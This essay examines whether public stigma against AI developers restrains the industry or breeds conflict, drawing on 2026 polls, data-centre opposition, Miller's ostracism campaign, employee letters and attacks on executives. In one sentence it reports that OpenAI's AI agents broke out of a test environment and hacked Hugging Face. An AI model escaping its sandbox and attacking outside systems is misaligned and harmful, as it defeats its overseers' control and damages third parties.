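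Threats frightened Huntingdon's suppliers into withdrawing, and there is no sign that they were ashamed of working with the company. Their withdrawal is therefore evidence of how few people can disrupt a company's supply chain, but not much evidence of what disapproval alone can do. Visa and Mastercard faced no such threats when they left Pornhub, and no government offered to process the site's payments in their place.

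Both campaigns are well known because of their violence, so we can't use them to estimate how often a partial stigma leads to violence. Many people disapprove of gambling or eating meat, and very few attack anyone over it. But a movement can become violent with very few violent members. If each of 100,000 supporters independently had a one in 100,000 chance of attacking someone, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one attack. Wider agreement wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, since it adds supporters. Almost everyone condemns child abuse, and vigilantes still attack people they suspect of it. But wider agreement does leave the people attacked with fewer allies who would retaliate, which makes a feud less likely.

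### Four possible outcomes

A stigma causes conflict mainly when its targets reject the rule and have defenders. Its power to restrain them depends more on whether they need something from people who would lose little by refusing it. A target can have many defenders and still rely on a bank that is nervous about serving it, so conflict and restraint can occur together or separately.

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Example |
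|---|---|---|
| Restraint with little conflict | People can obey cheaply, and penalties rise no faster than opinion | Limits on smoking indoors |
| Conflict with little restraint | The targets have strong allies and can replace what they lose | The French reactor at Creys-Malville, which went ahead after a protester died there in 1977 |
| Both | A determined group reaches an essential supplier or a rare provider, while many people reject its rule | Huntingdon Life Sciences |
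| Neither | Critics disapprove but do nothing, or are afraid to act | Mild disdain for legal pornography |

Some conditions favour one outcome at first and another later. If critics are afraid to speak, their views may cause neither conflict nor restraint for years, until a poll or scandal reveals how many people share them. The experiment by Koch and colleagues suggests that the critics then have a good chance of reaching a compromise if they talk to their opponents before anyone has been punished. Such a compromise would slow the technology without stopping it. If the critics begin with punishment, later talks are more likely to fail.

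Conflict can also undo restraint by bringing in a more powerful defender. Huntingdon's bank dropped it because one customer was not worth the danger, but a government could withstand the danger and took the bank's place. A government that considered AI vital could likewise replace suppliers that had left a developer, though it would find it much harder to replace engineers who had resigned.

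## Is stigma against AI developers slowing them or dividing people?

American opinion of AI has soured since Miller wrote his 2023 essay. He expected a backlash within five to twenty years, so this has come a little early. But for his argument to hold, people must also blame the developers as well as fear the technology, and act on that blame in ways that deprive developers of staff, money or equipment. There is some evidence that people blame developers, but very little that developers have lost anything except sites for data centres.

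### How widespread is the worry?

In a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

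Because poll answers depend on the wording, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected participants. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent chose good and 55 percent chose harm.

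Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37 percent of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. Among people aged 30 and older, most of the increase since then came in the first two years. Among adults under 30, concern is still rising and has reached 55 percent. AI companies will recruit many of their future engineers from this group, so its opinion matters more to Miller's case than its size would suggest.

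Wording makes an even bigger difference to answers about extinction. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent rated the risk of human extinction from AI as high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Neither question measures how much people would give up to reduce the danger.

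This kind of worry is not yet stigma. By the autumn of 2026, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown, so people who said AI was moving too fast shared that view with some of the developers' own leaders. Many critics also use the companies' products. In the October poll, 57 percent of respondents said AI was bad for society, but half of all respondents said it was good for them personally.

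Opinion also differs between countries. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Stanford University's annual AI report found the most optimism in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore (PC Gamer, *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*). Only Australians and Indians were more nervous than Americans, so the division isn't simply between the West and everyone else. A stigma that grew out of this worry would be partial. It could be strong in the United States, where most of the leading developers work, and weak in countries that might welcome them.

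### Do people blame the developers?

Surveys about the developers mostly ask about trust. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports a 2026 Pew survey in which 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

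Individual executives are distrusted too. A poll for CNBC asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine of them to act responsibly on AI, and a majority distrusted each one. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* puts distrust at 75 percent for both Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) puts it at 69 percent for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35 percent trusting him and 65 percent not. Those two figures add up to 100, so people who had never heard of an executive apparently still had to choose, and many of them probably chose distrust. This may be why Amodei, who is less famous than Altman, did worse.

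A survey of 1,566 registered voters ranked the two men in the opposite order. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives Amodei a net rating of −33, meaning negative opinions of him outnumbered positive ones by 33 percentage points. Altman's rating was −51, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the worst, at −66. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in telling companies they have a problem with it.

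But one of its findings suggests that the public doesn't condemn AI development as such. Voters disliked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's X and xAI by 20 to 42 points, but liked Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple by an average of 20 points. Google builds some of the world's most advanced AI, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg's rating probably reflects opinions of Facebook more than of Meta's AI research.

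Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amodei called AI's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people had been suspicious of companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI was only the latest case. He didn't expect publicity to change this, though he thought actually curing cancer might. This explanation is convenient for the head of an AI company, and the voters' fondness for Google and Microsoft doesn't fit it very well. But if he is even partly right, some of the hostility would remain even if his company switched from AI to another product.

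Distrust of a chief executive is also very different from the treatment Miller described. Someone can distrust Altman and still be proud of a daughter who works for him.

Stigma against people who use AI at work is better documented. In a study by the software company Atlassian, participants judged hypothetical colleagues who admitted using AI to be much lazier than others, and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project, even though the work was identical. Mint's *Studying the effects of AI is harder* argues that such penalties encourage workers to hide what they do. This stigma falls on customers rather than developers, and a developer loses no revenue when a worker uses its chatbot in secret.

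### What have developers lost?

Hostility among young people could make recruitment harder, but the leading AI companies employ only thousands of people, so a willing minority can fill their jobs. The people around an engineer also view AI differently from the general public. In a 2024 Pew survey that PC Gamer discusses, 73 percent of AI experts expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23 percent of American adults. The experts were authors and speakers at AI conferences, which makes them unreliable judges of AI but a fair sample of the colleagues whose approval an engineer would want.

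Some executives are hurt by the hostility but discount it. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers". Rahul Vohra, who runs the email company Superhuman Mail, said his company didn't "really see" the negative polls. Ashforth and Kreiner found that workers in discredited trades similarly blamed criticism on ignorance.

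Investors have shown no general reluctance to fund AI developers. The Stanford report found that investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, with private investment growing the most. Miller's spiral of falling share prices had not begun. Suppliers had not stopped dealing with AI developers either. Nvidia's profits depend on them, and a competitor was willing to rent Anthropic a whole data centre.

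*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, and also postponed its plans to sell shares to the public. Two months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Public hostility may have made the company more careful, but a company that thinks a model is unsafe has reasons to withhold it even if the public isn't hostile.

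### Opposition to data centres

Resistance to data centres is the clearest case of people withholding something that developers need. In the October poll, 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centres in the country, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. Opposition to a local data centre was higher in rural areas (78 percent), where developers build many of their largest sites, than in cities (69 percent).

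Communities have acted on these views. Data Center Watch, which tracks the protests, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. These totals exaggerate the industry's losses, because many delayed projects go ahead later and a developer that fails in one county can apply in another.

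A developer needs approval from only one place to build a data centre. Suppose it has ten suitable counties to choose from, and each has an independent 72 percent chance of refusing, which is the share of Americans who oppose a data centre nearby. The chance that all ten refuse is about 4 percent. The developer may still lose months on failed applications and end up with a site that has a worse power supply. Refusals will hurt more if it needs several sites at once.

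The opponents' motives have little to do with the ethics of building superintelligence. Common Dreams describes campaigns against high electricity bills, heavy water use and the small number of permanent jobs. In the Veleonis survey, half of the voters named electricity, water or other environmental costs, though 33 percent would oppose a nearby project whatever the details. Most of these objections would also apply to an aluminium smelter. A developer can address some of them by paying for its own power plant, but that would not address a fear of extinction.

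People who fear that AI could cause human extinction can also join campaigns against data centres, and a planning board doesn't have to agree with them about AI to reject a site. Local officials' refusal over evacuation plans helped opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant in a similar way. The data centre protests may therefore owe very little to stigma against AI developers and still slow AI more than that stigma does.

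### Why growth doesn't settle the matter

The industry has grown very quickly despite the hostility. The AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter still doubles about every nine months, and Anthropic spends about 90 times as much on computing and infrastructure as it did in 2023.

Growth on this scale shows that stigma has not stopped the industry, but as with pornography, it does not show that stigma has had no effect. Suppose that without stigma the quarterly additions would have doubled every eight months, growing 2.83-fold in a year instead of 2.52-fold. After one year, the industry would be adding 11 percent less capacity than it could have, and after two years 21 percent less. An observer would see only rapid growth. Even someone who spotted the shortfall would have trouble attributing it to stigma, since chips and electricity are scarce too.

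Comparing one year with another could be even more misleading. Rapid growth brings more data centres to protest against and makes more workers fear for their jobs, so hostility will tend to be highest when the industry is growing fastest. A researcher who looked only at yearly figures might conclude that stigma helped AI companies grow.

### Whom should a stigma cover?

In September 2025 Miller made his case at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, a gathering of the American nationalist right with about 1,200 registered attendees. In his published speech, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he argued that superintelligence would threaten human survival and, even if people survived, would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He called for a worldwide campaign to ostracise anyone trying to build it and treat them as traitors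 to their nation and apostates from their faith. Republicans then held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Miller thought that AI safety advocates, who mostly lean left, were neglecting potential allies.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, was the reader who warned that liberals might embrace AI simply because conservatives hated it. He had expected to like the speech because he also wanted to win over conservatives, but he thought much of it demonised people instead of looking for common ground. He suggested that Miller could have argued that chatbots were affecting relationships so badly that even liberals were worried about the sanctity of marriage. That argument would appeal to conservative values without giving liberals a reason to take the other side.

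Miller replied that different audiences need different arguments, and that he would talk to liberals about inequality. Politicians often do this, but it works best when the audiences don't hear each other's speeches, and both could watch Miller's on YouTube. Another reader argued that a company can easily escape a stigma based on its product's politics. If conservatives object to AI because chatbots sound liberal, the company can win them back with a conservative chatbot and continue towards superintelligence.

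Miller's allies also disagreed with him about whom to blame. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, supported stigma for people responsible for developing the most advanced AI, but not for others associated with AI, such as engineers who work on self-driving cars or people trying to stop AI. Miller largely agreed, saying that only those trying to build a "Sand God" needed heavy stigma. But in another discussion, he included safety researchers at AI companies among the "Bad Guys".

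Habryka's narrow stigma gives an engineer more reason to leave a frontier laboratory than a broad one would, because she can escape it by moving to a self-driving car company. By Bénabou and Tirole's reasoning, a broad stigma may also be a weaker signal of character, because a category that includes most of the software industry will contain many ordinary people. But a narrow stigma requires outsiders to know who does what, and a neighbour may know that someone works in AI without knowing whether she trains frontier models or tests them for dangerous behaviour.

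Some people who agreed that the work was terrible objected to calling AI developers evil. One argued that it would cut off communication and make it harder for a person to change sides gradually. Miller answered that AI developers and safety experts had been talking for a decade without slowing anything, and that critics should polarise the issue while they still had influence. But he also wanted developers to be able to redeem themselves, after a period of shame and ostracism, by exposing what they had seen at their companies.

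An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to shame, joined the discussion and doubted that the tactic would work. Some participants had compared AI developers to Nazis, which he found abhorrent because much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust. He didn't want to talk to people who made such comparisons, whether or not they boycotted him. We can't infer from one reply how researchers in general would react, and those quietly thinking of resigning are unlikely to say so in public. But he took the risks of AI seriously and had come to the forum to hear other opinions. A campaign that alienates someone like him may lose a sympathizer inside a company without getting him to leave.

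Another commenter pointed out that AI developers mostly socialise with other developers and admirers of technology, so they would hardly notice being shunned by strangers. The commenter preferred a boycott of the big technology companies. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. The commenter's objection to stigma and Miller's objection to a boycott both seem right.

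### A norm for people who join AI companies

Bagiński and Buteau, two writers who favour a ban on AGI, proposed a more modest norm for people who believe that AI could wipe out humanity but take jobs at AI companies hoping to make it safer. Under this norm, these employees should say publicly that the current race is unacceptable and that they would prefer a ban. Their friends and colleagues should praise those who speak out as heroic and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join in silence. Staff with influence should press their company to promise not to retaliate against anyone who speaks out, and make any refusal public.

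Bagiński and Buteau give three reasons for the norm. Silence prevents people from learning how many others share their views. Working at a company can slowly corrupt someone's judgement, whether or not they speak out. Silent idealists also give an excuse to people who want to join for money or prestige. The norm requires much less than resignation, and friends whose opinion matters to the newcomer would enforce it.

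Several employees of AI companies replied to the proposal *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, said a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee stayed because Anthropic's influence seemed valuable, but would probably quit if much of the staff at other companies felt the same way. This employee accepts much of the moral case but has what Granovetter would call a high threshold for quitting.

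A safety researcher at Google DeepMind was more doubtful. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that he had better uses for his influence inside the company, which he might lose if he embarrassed it. An employee who supported a ban in a podcast interview might not get permission to do another. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to say publicly that the world should shut their companies down. Another participant thought that even 12 respected people at one company would make it easier for their colleagues to speak.

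In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had over 20 times as many signatures as the DeepMind researcher thought possible for the statement he had in mind, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because its request was much milder. Employees seem far more willing to speak when the text accuses nobody and many others sign it at the same time. The letter is also evidence against a simple split between critics outside the industry and defenders inside it.

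*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept their safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Disapproval inside these companies can therefore fall on the person who objects to the work. Stigma from outside would have to outweigh that disapproval, which may be difficult because engineers probably spend more time with colleagues than with anyone else.

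Not everyone who worries about AI accepts that they should stay away from the companies developing it. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt criticised 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, for listing jobs at AI laboratories. 80,000 Hours replied that safety research there could be the best career step for some people. A researcher who wants to join such a company can therefore find respected advisers on either side.

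### Has AI become a party issue?

If partial stigma divides people, the division might show up in party politics. On most questions, majorities of American Democrats and Republicans take the same side, though the majorities differ in size. YouGov (2026), which polls volunteers from an online panel, found almost no gap between the parties in early June.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
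|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (June) | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited about AI (June) | 56% | 49% | Roser |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | 76% | 54% | Pointer |
| AI is bad for society (October) | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (October) | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
| Against a data centre in their own community (October) | 81% | 58% | The Pulse of NH |

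The gaps between the parties are wider in the autumn surveys, but the questions and methods also differ, so the table can't show that the parties moved apart. However, Pew's September report described Democrats as now the more worried party, which suggests that this is a recent change.

Sotala feared that conservative hostility would turn liberals into defenders of AI. Instead, Republicans are now more inclined to defend it, and President Trump is a more likely cause than anything Miller said. Trump supports data centres, wants to stay ahead of China and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the October poll, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. Among MAGA Republicans, 53 percent also supported building more data centres, compared with 30 percent of all Americans. These voters may be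 following a leader they already trusted rather than reacting against AI's critics. Still, Sotala's general point holds up fairly well, since a person's party now helps predict whether they will defend the industry.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains that when people sort themselves into camps that disagree about everything, they stereotype one another more easily and conflict is more likely to escalate. Each camp also has fewer "surprising validators", supporters whom the other side takes more seriously because it didn't expect them to agree with that camp. A Republican senator who wants to restrict AI is useful to AI's critics for this reason.

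Critics of AI developers are split. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers. Bristow and colleagues point out that the two groups want many of the same regulations and share a low opinion of how companies handle ethics. People who agree that developers behave badly may still find it hard to form one movement if each group thinks the other is condemning developers for the wrong thing.

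Americans haven't divided completely along party lines over AI. More than half of Republicans want stronger regulation and oppose a data centre near their homes. In the October poll, 49 percent of respondents trusted neither party on AI, while 26 percent trusted the Democrats more and 19 percent trusted the Republicans more. The figures for the two parties had been roughly equal in April, so the Democrats may have gained a little from the issue.

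Campaign money for the November 2026 elections did not divide neatly by party either. In August 2025, investors and executives including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups set out to help candidates from each party. The contest was fierce, but each side had money from an AI developer or a developer's president, so it is hard to describe as a fight between people who think AI development is shameful and people who don't.

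### Threats and attacks

Zoltu's prediction was about bloodshed, and there have been some serious incidents. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after it received information about a threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man whom they accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and named executives and investors.

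If the prosecutors are right, opposition to AI was part of the motive in the second case, but stigma may not have been. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone has a reason to attack it even if the rest of society admires its staff, and a campaign that only explained the risk, without condemning anybody, could lead someone to that belief. Stigma might make an attack more likely by persuading such a person that the victims deserve it or that others would approve. To tell whether stigma contributed, investigators would need to know what the suspect had read and whom he talked to, and even that might not be enough.

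Violence is also extremely rare compared with worry about AI. Quinnipiac found that 38 percent of Americans, or about 100 million adults, were very concerned about human survival, and almost none of them have threatened anyone. But a few more attacks on AI executives could lead the state to help the industry, as happened with Huntingdon Life Sciences. They could also give the American government, which already favours AI, a reason to treat AI's critics as a security threat.
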